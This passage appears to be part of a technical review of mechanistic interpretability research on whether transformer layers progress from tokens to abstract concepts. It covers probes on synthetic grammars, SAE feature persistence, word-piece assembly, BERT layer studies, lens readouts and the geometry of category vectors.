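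A network could predict well without using the tree, so the researchers also trained networks on strings from altered trees, in which the upper branches no longer created any correlation between neighbouring blocks of tokens. They trained these networks to identify the root symbol, then tested them on strings from the full tree. The networks were as accurate as belief propagation calculated with the altered tree instead of the full one. Networks that had only memorised common strings would have had no particular reason to match that accuracy.

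The attention maps of the masked-token networks showed early layers mixing neighbouring tokens and later layers mixing progressively larger blocks, as belief propagation does in its upward pass. Garnier-Brun and colleagues then trained a small neural network on each layer to predict the hidden symbols above each token. These readouts were accurate for symbols up to the same level as the layer, and worse for higher ones. A readout this flexible might infer some of the higher-level symbols itself, but the readouts for every layer had the same training data, so the differences between layers must come from the transformer.

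The algorithm normally takes eight steps on this tree, four up and four down. The researchers hand-designed weights that get the same result in four layers by storing extra information at each position. This shows that four layers are enough, but not that the trained networks use the same method.

They also chose the number of layers to match the number of levels, so a network that climbed one level per layer had to use every layer. A language model with 80 layers does not have this constraint. These networks could also use the tokens on both sides of the gap, whereas a language model can use only the tokens to the left, and the highest symbols remain uncertain until late in the text.

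### The shape of the whole tree

The probes described so far identify one symbol at a time. A structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, tests whether the arrangement of a model's vectors matches a whole parse tree. It learns a matrix B that makes the squared distance

d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

as close as possible to the number of steps between words i and j in the tree. In *The barn owl caught a mouse*, a grammarian might link "the" and "barn" to "owl", "owl" and "mouse" to "caught", and "a" to "mouse". The path from "barn" to "mouse" then has three steps. To score the probe, researchers connect all the words using the shortest total distance and count how many links match the true tree. If four of the five links match, the score is 0.8.

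*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) applied this probe to a 16-layer model with 17 million parameters, trained on PCFG-generated documents that were divided into sections, paragraphs and sentences. The score reached about 0.9 in layers 5 to 10 and was lower in earlier and later layers. It rose steeply during training, so training produced at least part of what the probe detected.

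A peak in the middle layers is hard to reconcile with a steady climb to the top layer. But a structural probe gives one score for the whole tree, so it does not show whether short phrases become readable in earlier layers than long ones or whether the middle layers contain every level at once.

The main aim of the study was to explain three mechanisms that researchers often find in language models:

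- An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.
- A function vector is an internal vector that summarises a task from a few examples. Inserting it into a prompt without examples makes the right answer more likely.
- The Hydra effect occurs when one layer compensates for the removal of another.

The model trained on the PCFG developed induction heads and function vectors after about 6,000 training steps. It also showed the Hydra effect, in which a later layer compensates for a removed one. An identical model trained on n-gram text, in which each token depends only on a fixed number of previous ones, showed none of the three. However, Rohweder and colleagues measured the Hydra effect by how much removing a layer lowered the correct token's score one layer later. That drop looks more like evidence that the later layer depends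 on the removed one than that it compensates for it.

They conclude that a hierarchy in the data is sufficient for these mechanisms but not necessary, citing earlier work in which induction heads formed without one. Even the sufficiency is hard to attribute to the hierarchy itself, because their PCFG text has both nested structure and long-range dependencies, while their n-gram text has neither. Only the last few tokens matter in n-gram text, so copying from far back is useless there. The theorem they offer as an explanation assumes one hidden variable that affects distant parts of a text, which is also true of a flat topic model. A stronger comparison would use text with long-range dependencies and no nesting.

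### One layer for each level?

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, tested more closely whether layers match levels. They trained a five-layer transformer to predict the next token in 32-token strings from a Random Hierarchy Model with five hidden levels. After training on 268 million strings, the model's loss was within 0.007 nats of the best possible value at every position.

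Instead of training probes, they ran the regression in the opposite direction. They expressed the vector at each position as a sum of codes, one for each of the 63 tokens and hidden variables in the tree, plus a remainder:

φ = code(Z₁) + code(Z₂) + … + code(Z₆₃) + ε.

The regression avoids a common problem with probes. If a vector contains only the current token, a probe could still predict the token's parent better than chance, because tokens are correlated with their parents. In the regression, the token already explains the whole vector, so the parent's code is zero.

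If each layer computes one level, layer 1 should contain a level-1 variable at the end of each pair of tokens, layer 2 a level-2 variable at the end of each group of four, and so on. The table shows how much of the vector's variance came from the variable whose tokens had just ended.

| Hidden level | Position | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 3 (%) | Layer 4 (%) | Layer 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
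| 1 | 2 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | <0.1 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| 3 | 8 | <0.1 | 2.6 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 16 | <0.1 | <0.1 | <0.1 | 7.5 | 4.6 |

The first three rows fit the prediction very well, but they show the positions where the fit is best. Across the whole string, only layers 1 and 2 fit cleanly. Layer 3 already contains part of the level-4 variable at positions 12 to 15, before all of that variable's tokens have appeared. Layer 4 adds little that is specific to level 4, and 30–50% of its variance at most positions is not a sum of separate codes. Layer 5 shifts towards representing the output. At position 30, for example, the code for the next pair of tokens, which the model has not yet seen, makes up 51% of the variance.

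The level-4 variable has no layer of its own. Its code is strongest in layer 5 at position 20, four tokens after its span ends, where it accounts for only 31.5% of the variance. Yet the model's predictions are almost perfect, so a network can evidently use a tree well without representing every level cleanly in its own layer. A variable that accounts for little of the variance may still be easy to read with a probe, so the low figures do not mean that the information is missing.

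These results all come from one grammar and one training run, and the number of layers again equals the number of levels. The blurring in layers 3 and 4 could be specific to this run. Training a 20-layer model on the same strings could show whether it spreads each level over four layers or represents the whole tree in its early layers.

### How long a layer's contents last

Nobody knows the true tree behind ordinary text, so Cagnetta and Acevedo looked for a measurable sign of high-level representations that didn't require knowing the tree. In the Random Hierarchy Model, higher-level symbols cover more tokens. If a layer represents high-level symbols for as long as they apply, its vectors at distant positions should have something in common.

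They measure this with the autocorrelation of a layer ℓ at a distance, or lag, of τ tokens:

c_ℓ(τ) = E[φ(T − τ) · φ(T)].

Here φ(t) is the layer's vector at position t, after subtracting the average vector for that position and rescaling so that the average squared length is 1. T is a fixed position near the end of the text, and E is an average over many texts. If the vectors at two positions are unrelated, the autocorrelation is 0. If 10% of the variance comes from a topic that stays the same throughout the text, and nothing else is shared, the autocorrelation is 0.1 at every lag. If that 10% comes from the current phrase instead, it contributes only at lags short enough that both positions are in the same phrase.

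In the synthetic model, the autocorrelation of layers 3 and 4 falls in steps as the lag increases, with steps where the spans of known hidden variables end. For example, layer 4's autocorrelation falls by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8, where a level-3 variable stops applying. Codes that stay in place over their spans explain most of the autocorrelation at short lags. The steps appeared one at a time during training, as the model learned successive levels.

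However, even with a known tree, the autocorrelation in this model falls after layer 3, so the layers nearest the output do not have the longest memory. At lags 1 to 7, it is two to four times smaller in layer 4 than in layer 3, and in layer 5 it peaks at a tenth of the layer 3 value.

A rise in autocorrelation with depth is not, by itself, evidence that a network has learned anything, because the synthetic model showed one before training. Its autocorrelation was then the same at every lag and rose from 0.013 in layer 1 to 0.066 in layer 4. Untrained attention averages over nearly all the preceding tokens, so vectors at different positions have much of their content in common, and each layer adds to this shared content. Training removed this effect from the synthetic model.

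### Persistence in five language models

For ordinary text, Cagnetta and Acevedo used SAE features as stand-ins for hidden variables. They define a feature's persistence as the average number of consecutive tokens for which it stays active. They measured the persistence of the 1,000 most active features at each layer of Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, using text from Wikipedia and The Pile, a large mixed collection.

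Persistence rose with depth in all five models. Most of the rise came in the first half of the network, and persistence levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter. Total autocorrelation, the sum of c_ℓ(τ) over all lags, also rose with depth. Its correlation with mean persistence across layers was between 0.59 and 0.92, depending on the model and text collection. These correlations are weaker evidence of a link than they seem, because any two quantities that rise with depth will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

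Features that are active more often will have longer runs by chance. A feature active on a random 5% of tokens has an average run of 1/(1 − 0.05), or about 1.05 tokens. To check whether this could explain the result, the researchers shuffled the positions within each text, which changes the order but not how often each feature is active. In Gemma 2 2B, mean persistence rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper ones before shuffling, but stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 at all layers afterward. Most of the rise therefore depends on the order of the text.

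Most runs are still short. An average of 1.8 tokens is less than a typical noun phrase, though some features last for tens of tokens. SAEs sometimes miss a token in the middle of a run, but the averages stay short even when gaps of one token are ignored, which lengthens them by 10–44%. The increase with depth is real, but a typical feature goes from lasting one token to lasting slightly longer, which is too small a change to be a shift from words to topics.

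Shuffling affected autocorrelation differently. It removed the decay with distance but left a constant level, which was higher in deeper layers. This level comes from each text's average vector, which is the same at every position. When the researchers subtracted this average from every vector, total autocorrelation rose only through the first half of the network and then roughly levelled off, though in Gemma 2 9B it fell slightly in the second half.

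The continued growth in the deepest layers therefore comes from information shared across the whole text. That information may well be meaningful, and could include the topic, language, author's style or web page format. The growth is not evidence of a tree, because a flat topic model, with one fixed mixture of topics per document, would produce the same constant level. Some of the growth might also come from the averaging seen in the untrained network, an effect Cagnetta and Acevedo measured only in the synthetic model.

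Removing the average raised the correlation with mean persistence in four of the models and lowered it slightly in Gemma 2 9B, to just over 0.5.

### Removing persistent features

Cagnetta and Acevedo then tested whether persistent features account for the autocorrelation. They took 500 long runs of the most persistent features in the deepest layer that had an SAE. In each run, they removed the feature's direction from every vector except the last, then measured how much less similar those vectors became to the last one.

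| What they removed | Fall in autocorrelation (%) |
|---|---|
| One persistent feature | 3.0 to 13.3 |
| Three persistent features | 4.4 to 24.3 |
| All active features | 43.7 to 68.3 |
| One active but non-persistent feature | 0 to 0.7 |

The ranges cover the five models and two text collections. The striking contrast between the persistent feature and the non-persistent one comes from a comparison that is not quite fair. In Gemma 2 9B, the persistent feature typically accounted for 1.2% of a vector's squared length and the non-persistent one for 0.29%, so removing the persistent feature took away about four times as much.

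The definitions also come close to guaranteeing this result. Autocorrelation measures what the vectors at two positions have in common, and a persistent feature is active at both, so removing it from one will usually reduce the autocorrelation. The useful information is in the size of the reduction. One feature among thousands can account for several per cent of the autocorrelation, but no single feature, even the most persistent, explains most of it.

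Some of the effect remained even where the SAE showed the feature as inactive. When the researchers compared the vectors with the token just after the run, where this was the case, removing the feature from Pythia still lowered the autocorrelation by about 8%, compared with the earlier 12–13%. The removed direction may have overlapped with something else in the vectors, or the SAE may have recorded the end of the run too early.

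The researchers measured changes in the similarity of internal vectors, not in the next-token predictions, so they did not test what the model does with persistent features. A feature could persist for a whole page and contribute to autocorrelation without affecting any prediction.

### A long-lasting feature need not be abstract

In the Random Hierarchy Model, a variable's level determines how many tokens it covers, so duration is a good measure of level. This isn't necessarily true in ordinary text. Features for quoted text, capital letters or French may stay active for a hundred tokens, though none of them represents an abstract idea about the content. Conversely, a feature that detects negation may be active only on the word "not", even though that word can reverse the meaning of a whole sentence.

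How long a feature stays active is even weaker evidence about categories. In "The barn owl caught a mouse", a feature for owls and a feature for birds could switch on at the same word and off at the next, even though "bird" is the more general concept. If features stay active longer in deeper layers, that is therefore evidence about spans of text and only indirectly about a part-whole hierarchy, and it is not evidence for a category hierarchy.

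Some evidence supports a looser connection between duration and meaning. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) assume that the meaning of a text changes slowly while its grammar changes quickly. They assign 20% of an SAE's features to a high-level group and the rest to a low-level group. They add a term to the training loss that is lower when the high-level features are similar at neighbouring tokens and different between texts. The low-level features account for whatever the high-level ones leave out.

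The researchers tested these SAEs on exam questions in subjects such as European history and medicine. The high-level features grouped tokens by subject, and the low-level ones grouped them by part of speech. Probe results were consistent with this grouping. Compared with SAEs trained without the extra term, these SAEs made the subject easier to identify and lost little or no information about grammar.

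The SAEs were trained without subject labels, so this is fair evidence that slowly changing features tend to carry meaning. But the high-level features also grouped tokens by the question they came from, as expected, because the loss rewards features for distinguishing one text from another, whatever the difference is. A feature that identifies a single exam question can be stable even though it isn't general. Bhalla and colleagues also built the separation into the training, so the existence of a slow group does not by itself reveal anything about the model.

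Cagnetta and Acevedo report that other temporal SAEs lead to the same conclusion: features related to meaning change slowly along a text, while those for particular words and syntax change quickly. One of the studies they cite is *Priors in Time* (2025), by Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues. Another is *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Haoyan Luo, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and Mateja Jamnik, which does not divide the features into two groups in advance. Instead, every feature j has a running state,

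hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t),

where aⱼ(t) is its activity at the current token and training sets λⱼ between 0 and 1. With λⱼ = 0, the state is just the current activity. With λⱼ = 0.9, the effect of one token takes about seven more tokens to fall by half.

Bhalla and colleagues trained each SAE on a single layer, either layer 8 of Pythia-160M or layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each layer yielded both slow features related to the text's topic and fast features related to grammar. If one layer contains several timescales, average persistence could rise from layer to layer because the proportion of slow features grows, even if no layer is devoted to one level of a tree.

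## What changes from early to late layers in large language models

Ordinary text has no known tree, so researchers follow words and phrases through a model and test what the vectors contain at each layer. For example, Llama 2's tokeniser splits "Northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. The model has to combine these pieces before it can use the word's meaning, but its last layer has to produce scores for single tokens. Information about meaning therefore tends to become easier to read from the vectors in the first part of the network and harder to read later on, which is not what we would expect if the layers progressed steadily from tokens to concepts.

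### From word pieces to whole words

A word split into several tokens, like a phrase in an artificial grammar, is complete only at its last piece. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the vector at that position comes to represent the whole word. They took words that are normally a single token in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and split them into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the vector at the last piece with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. By layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases, but the match got worse in later layers.

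This test cannot work for "northeastern", which has no embedding of its own. For such words, Kaplan and colleagues used a technique from *Patchscopes* (2024), which copies a vector into a different prompt and lets the model continue. They asked the model to repeat a word twice, with the copied vector in place of the word. The model wrote out the correct word 64% of the time when given vectors from layers 5 to 7, although it had never received such vectors as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. The model may never form a single representation of those words, or it may form one that its early layers cannot use.

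Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to find out which parts of the network join word pieces. They also split single-token words, and counted a split as successful if, just before the final layer, the vector at the last piece was close to the vector for the unsplit word. Llama 2 7B recovers "poor" from "po" and "or" with a similarity of 0.91, but reaches only 0.48 for "error" from "err" and "or". Both splits end in "or", so the difference must come from the first piece. Across 6,409 such pairs, copying just the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap on average.

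They then compared words that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food". Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the same layer's MLP output closed 53%. Attention evidently brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current piece.

Kaplan and colleagues think the MLPs look the word up in a kind of internal lexicon. When they removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers, the share of words recovered fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs made little difference. Busigin and Pinter agree that the MLP is necessary but argue against a lookup, because the match improved smoothly as they scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength. This smooth improvement is weak evidence, since adding half of a looked-up vector could also move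 the result part of the way.

The two studies also report different depths, but they measure different things. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, the vector at the last piece of a two-piece word contained most of what the model needed by layer 2. That result requires only enough information for the remaining layers to finish processing the word. The match that Kaplan and colleagues measured requires the vector to resemble the word's input embedding, and it peaked at layer 15 of the same model. Neither figure comes from words like "northeastern", which the tokenizer always splits into pieces.

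As a model combines the tokens of a word, the individual tokens become harder to identify. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes to identify the token at a given position and the tokens just before it. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers at the last token of a multi-token word or name, but not at other positions.

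"Erasure" may be too strong a word. When Kaplan and colleagues copied a single vector into a new prompt, the model could often write out all the pieces of the word, so the information must still have been recoverable. The vector probably identifies the word, which the model can then spell but a linear probe trained on all kinds of positions cannot. Feucht and colleagues also tried to use the effect to list the units that a model treats as words. On Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered from Llama 2 7B were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% of those from Llama 3 8B. Even for Llama 2, the method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text.

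Models assemble names in a similar way. *Patchscopes* took the vector at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" from the early layers of Vicuna 13B, a 40-layer model. It copied the vector into a prompt that listed a few names with short descriptions, so that the model would describe what the vector represented.

| Layer | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
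| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens and other female sovereigns |
| 5 | A title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage |

The researchers saw the same gradual widening for most of the 400 names they tested. The descriptions were closest to Wikipedia's at around layer 5. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 40-layer model usually identifies what a name refers to before layer 20.

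The span of text behind the vector grows from one word to a whole name, as it would in a part-whole hierarchy. But the meaning goes from a country to a title and then to one particular woman, so it does not become more general.

### The origin of the ladder picture

Much of the popular account of layers goes back to research on BERT, the transformer trained to fill in masked words. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, compared where the model encodes eight kinds of linguistic information. Instead of probing each layer separately, they gave the probe a weighted sum of the vectors from all layers and let training choose the weights. They summarised the result for each task by its centre of gravity,

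Σ_ℓ ℓ · s_ℓ,

where s_ℓ is the weight on layer ℓ, and the weights sum to 1. If a probe puts weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 on layers 4, 6 and 8, the centre of gravity is 6.

They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement in score when layer ℓ becomes available, the expected layer for the task is

Σ_ℓ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ.

On both measures, the tasks followed the order in which older language software processed a sentence. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

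The centre of gravity is an average, so very different weights can give the same value. Equal weights on only layers 1 and 11 give a centre of 6, although the probe makes no use of layer 6. For two of the tasks about meaning, Tenney and colleagues found nearly uniform weights. Uniform weights over the embeddings and all 24 layers of the larger BERT give a centre of 12, so a middling value may only mean that the information is spread across all the layers. The two measures also put the same tasks at very different depths. Most of the improvement in scores came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow clues are enough for most examples and that only the difficult ones need the deeper layers.

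Individual sentences often departed from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on BERT's early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organisation (the sports team) only after they had identified "toronto" as the thing that was smoked. In this case, information about the whole sentence appeared in earlier layers than the correct label for one of its words.

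Other researchers soon questioned the pipeline. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) probed BERT models on Dutch in *What's so special about BERT's layers?* and concluded that even the information for a single task is spread over different parts of the network. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the earlier probing work and found no conclusive evidence that BERT separates surface form, syntax and meaning into different layers. Their own probe took account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers, and it detected stronger regularities than those linked to depth. They still consider BERT's structure linguistically grounded, but they doubt that layer depth is the best way to explain it.

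BERT can also use the words after a gap, so its layers need not resemble those of a next-token model.

### Single items, relations and analogies

Bogdan tested next-token models on three kinds of information, each involving more words than the last. In the simplest experiment, Llama 3.2 3B processed short texts such as "An apple", and a linear classifier at each layer predicted whether the object had a property such as being edible. The data covered 300 objects and 20 properties that people had listed for them.

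Further experiments tested relations between two items. One used people's ratings of how likely an object is to appear in a scene, such as a tractor on a farm. Another used ratings of how closely two words, such as "church" and "organ", are related. In a third, the classifier had to tell whether an animal would eat a particular food. Bogdan trained it on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse, so it could not succeed by learning which foods tend to be eaten.

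The last kind of information was whether an analogy made sense, as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" does. The harder invalid versions swapped the last two nouns, so each half still contained a related pair and the error was detectable only by comparing the halves.

| Model | Information | Peak layers | Share of the network's depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 28 layers | Property of one item | 2–7 | 7–25 |
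| Llama 3.2 3B, 28 layers | Relation between two items | 8–12 | 29–43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 28 layers | Four-item analogy | 10–15 | 36–54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 80 layers | Relations and analogies, early peak | 12–16 | 15–20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 80 layers | Relations and analogies, later peak | 25–33 | 31–41 |

The small model's results are good evidence for some kind of order. Items come clearly before relations, though the gap between relations and analogies is narrow. The order also makes computational sense, because a network can hardly compare two items before it has information about each. But it is not evidence of a category hierarchy. A relation between two items involves more words than a property of one item, but it is not a more general concept.

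The 80-layer model is harder to explain because of its early peak. Its later peak falls at about the same relative depth as the small model's peak for relations. Bogdan suggests that the large model may have two hierarchies, one for local meaning and one for wider context, or that it may use the wider context to revise its first local analysis. Bogdan acknowledges that both ideas are speculative.

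Bogdan's tests also did not confirm that grammar comes before meaning. Differences between past, present and future tense were most readable in layers 3 to 5, and grammatical errors were most readable in layers 3 and 4. These layers overlap with those where properties of objects were most readable. The difference between simple and perfect tenses became steadily more readable until layer 14 and stayed readable through the last layer.

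Grammar and meaning are hard to study separately, partly because sentences with different grammar usually differ in meaning too. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) separates the two by averaging. The average vector of many sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech retains their grammar, while their meanings roughly cancel out. To isolate a sentence's meaning, the researchers average the vectors of its translations into six languages, from Arabic to Turkish. They can then subtract either average from the sentence's original vector. The separation is approximate, since sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech also have the same length, and translations share names and numbers as well as meaning.

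### What the middle layers contain

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) takes another approach, which needs no list of properties. It measures the intrinsic dimension of each layer's vectors, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe how neighbouring vectors differ. The study used five models with 32 layers each and 20-token extracts from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection. The vectors had 4,096 entries, but their intrinsic dimension was in the tens.

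In four of the models, the dimension began to rise at around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it was high from about layer 17 to layer 23. Shuffling the words greatly reduced the peak, and untrained models had none, so the peak reflects something the models learned about language. Models whose peak began earlier also tended to predict text better.

Probes for syntactic and semantic properties did poorly before the peak and fairly well from about that point on. This fits the idea of a middle phase, but not a hierarchy that places meaning one level above grammar, because probes began to detect both at about the same depth. High dimension is also a doubtful measure of abstraction, because it indicates how many things vary independently, not how general they are. Vectors that distinguish ten species of owl may well need more dimensions than vectors that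 record only "bird".

Logic puzzles provide more direct evidence of abstract content. *A Modular Dataset to Demonstrate LLM Abstraction Capability* (2025) compared the vectors for corresponding tokens in different puzzle texts. In a Llama model, the embedding layer mostly reflected which token was present, while layers 10 to 20 reflected more of the puzzles' logical structure.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers examined the middle layers of a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the model's workspace to the part of human brain activity that people can describe and deliberately use. The researchers looked for internal content that the model could similarly put into words and reason with.

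They read this content with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change to the vector there alters the final vectors at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This produces a matrix J_ℓ, and the readout for a vector h is

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W_U is the unembedding and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the vector makes the model more likely to write at some point, if not immediately.

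In one test, the model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. The researchers applied the lens at "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". In later and later layers, the top words included "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, the readout switched to "edly", the piece the model was about to write.

Across many texts, the readouts were mostly noise until about 38% of the way through the network. From there to about 92%, they were meaningful, and the top word often stayed the same over several neighbouring tokens. After that, they matched the next token.

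The noise in the early layers might be a fault of the lens, so the researchers also ran a test without it. They replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit…". In the early layers, the model's vector followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% depth onwards, it was close to one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. So something does change at that depth, at least for country names.

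The model also uses the content that the lens reveals. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions to almost zero. It had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice questions or judging a text's sentiment.

Even so, calling these layers abstract would be misleading. Only about 25 lens directions were active at a time, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the vectors. The remainder included many features for syntax and other low-level details. The readouts also did not move from specific to general. "Arithmetic" appeared before "nine" or "seven", although it is the broader concept, because the model needs to identify the task before it can do the sum.

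### Back to single tokens

In the late layers, the role of the vector at each position shifts to predicting the next token. At "astern", the vector must give a high score to whatever comes next, perhaps "Ohio" or "coast", and no longer needs to resemble "northeastern". Kaplan and colleagues suggest that this shift explains the decline they saw after layer 15. *Patchscopes* offers the same explanation for the similar finding that facts about a person or place became harder to extract from the later layers.

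When the model writes "northeastern", its last layers have to turn the word back into pieces, starting with "n". Feucht and colleagues describe neurons in late layers, discovered in earlier research, that seem to help with this. Such a neuron might respond to "st" and raise the score of "rag", which helps the model complete "straggler".

Properties of single items also became slightly more readable again in the last layers of Bogdan's small model. One would expect this if the model returns from relations and context to particular words, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

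The most extensive evidence about late layers comes from *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). Csordás, Manning and Potts ran Llama 3.1 70B on maths problems, skipped one layer at a time, and recorded how the contributions of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed many of these contributions, while skipping one in the second half changed few, although it could still affect the next token. When they skipped a layer only at earlier positions, most layers in the second half had hardly any effect on later tokens.

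They also used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to the vectors at intermediate layers, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. From about the middle of the network, this prediction moved quickly towards the final one. At the same depth, layers switched from mostly cancelling what was already in the residual stream to mostly strengthening it. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mainly refines the probabilities for the next token and does not build higher-level features for other layers to use.

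All of Bogdan's peaks for the 80-layer Llama lie in the first half of the network, as we would expect from this conclusion. In the models that Cagnetta and Acevedo studied, most of the rise in feature persistence also came in the first half. The workspace in Claude seems to conflict with this conclusion, because abstract words remained in the readouts up to 92% depth. But those words may remain in the residual stream from earlier layers, or Claude may use its depth differently from Llama.

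### Other explanations for the order

Part of the apparent rise in abstraction may come from the distance between the relevant words and the word where the vector is read. In a further experiment, Bogdan added the same filler, about 100 words long, after each short test text and read the vector at the last filler word. The classifiers could still detect, for example, whether the two items at the start were related, but they worked best at much deeper layers than before. Putting the filler before the items had almost no effect, so the length of the text did not cause the shift.

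The information in this experiment was just as abstract as before, and the only difference was that the model had to carry it further. Bogdan concludes that deep layers can collect information from a wide stretch of text without making it more general. A researcher who tested only long texts could easily mistake this for a hierarchy of concepts, with facts about words in the early layers and facts about documents in the late ones.

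Depth may also reflect the number of steps a calculation takes. Joining word pieces is a clear example, because the result is always one word, however many pieces there are. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, Llama 2 took until layer 2 to join words split into two pieces, and until layer 6 for words split into six. In the longer words, each middle piece passed information towards the last piece about one layer later than the piece before it.

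The type of positional encoding mattered even more. The joining took one to five layers in models with rotary encoding, which represents the relative distance between tokens by rotating vectors, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. All twelve models did the same job, so the depth at which a word appears depends partly on engineering choices unrelated to language. OPT, the model with the unusually late peak in intrinsic dimension, was also the only one of those five models without rotary encoding. One model is too few to establish a connection, but it is a reason not to treat a late peak as a sign of more abstract processing.

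Harder questions might need more steps in the same way. *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024) proposes that models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers, and tests this with probes at several depths. One of its tests uses StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several reasoning steps. In two Qwen models, probes on these questions scored about 0.6 in the first layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores reached about 0.8 between half and two-thirds of the way through the layers, then fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in the last layer. The questions are difficult because the model has to combine facts, but the facts may be quite specific. The late peak is therefore evidence about difficulty, and only indirectly about the level of the concepts.

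Csordás and colleagues tested whether language models rely more on later layers for harder problems. They calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by how much each layer affects later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of steps in a chain of factual questions. They used only 20 examples at each level, so they could have missed a small effect. The score could also stay the same if the model solved the extra steps within the layers it already uses. But models that they trained from scratch on maths did use more of their depth for later steps of a calculation, so transformers can vary how much of their depth they use.

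If each layer handled a fixed level of the hierarchy, a deeper model would have room for higher levels. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training linear maps to predict the vectors of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. Tenney and colleagues had noticed something similar in the two sizes of BERT. But Bogdan found an extra early peak in the 80-layer Llama that is absent from the 28-layer model, and spreading the same computation over more layers would not produce it. Bogdan attributes the extra peak to scale, but only the larger model had been trained to follow instructions, so that training could also be the cause.

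## How categories and subcategories are arranged in representation space

Layer order provides little evidence about whether a model represents an owl as a kind of bird. Researchers have looked for category hierarchies mainly in the unembedding, where "owl", "trout" and "oak" each have a vector that doesn't change with the text. If category relations shape these vectors, the angles and distances between the vectors should reflect those relations.

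### Estimating a vector for a category

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) start from the requirement that adding the "animal" vector to a model's final residual-stream vector should make animal words more likely without favouring one animal over another. If it also made "owl" more likely relative to "trout", the vector would partly represent owls specifically.

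Because of the softmax, this requirement constrains the unembedding. Let ℓ_animal be the category vector and g(y) the unembedding vector of token y. Adding ℓ_animal changes the log-odds between two tokens (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) by

ℓ_animal · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

The change must be zero between two animals, so all animal words must have the same inner product with ℓ_animal. All non-animal words must also share a single, lower value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero.

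Real vectors meet this condition only roughly. Park and colleagues estimate the best available vector for a category w in four steps:

1. Collect the words in the category from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns and verbs by "is-a" relations. The list for "bird" includes "owl", "sparrow" and their plurals.
2. Subtract the average unembedding vector from every token's vector, then rescale the space so that the whole vocabulary varies equally in every direction. This rescaling is known as whitening.
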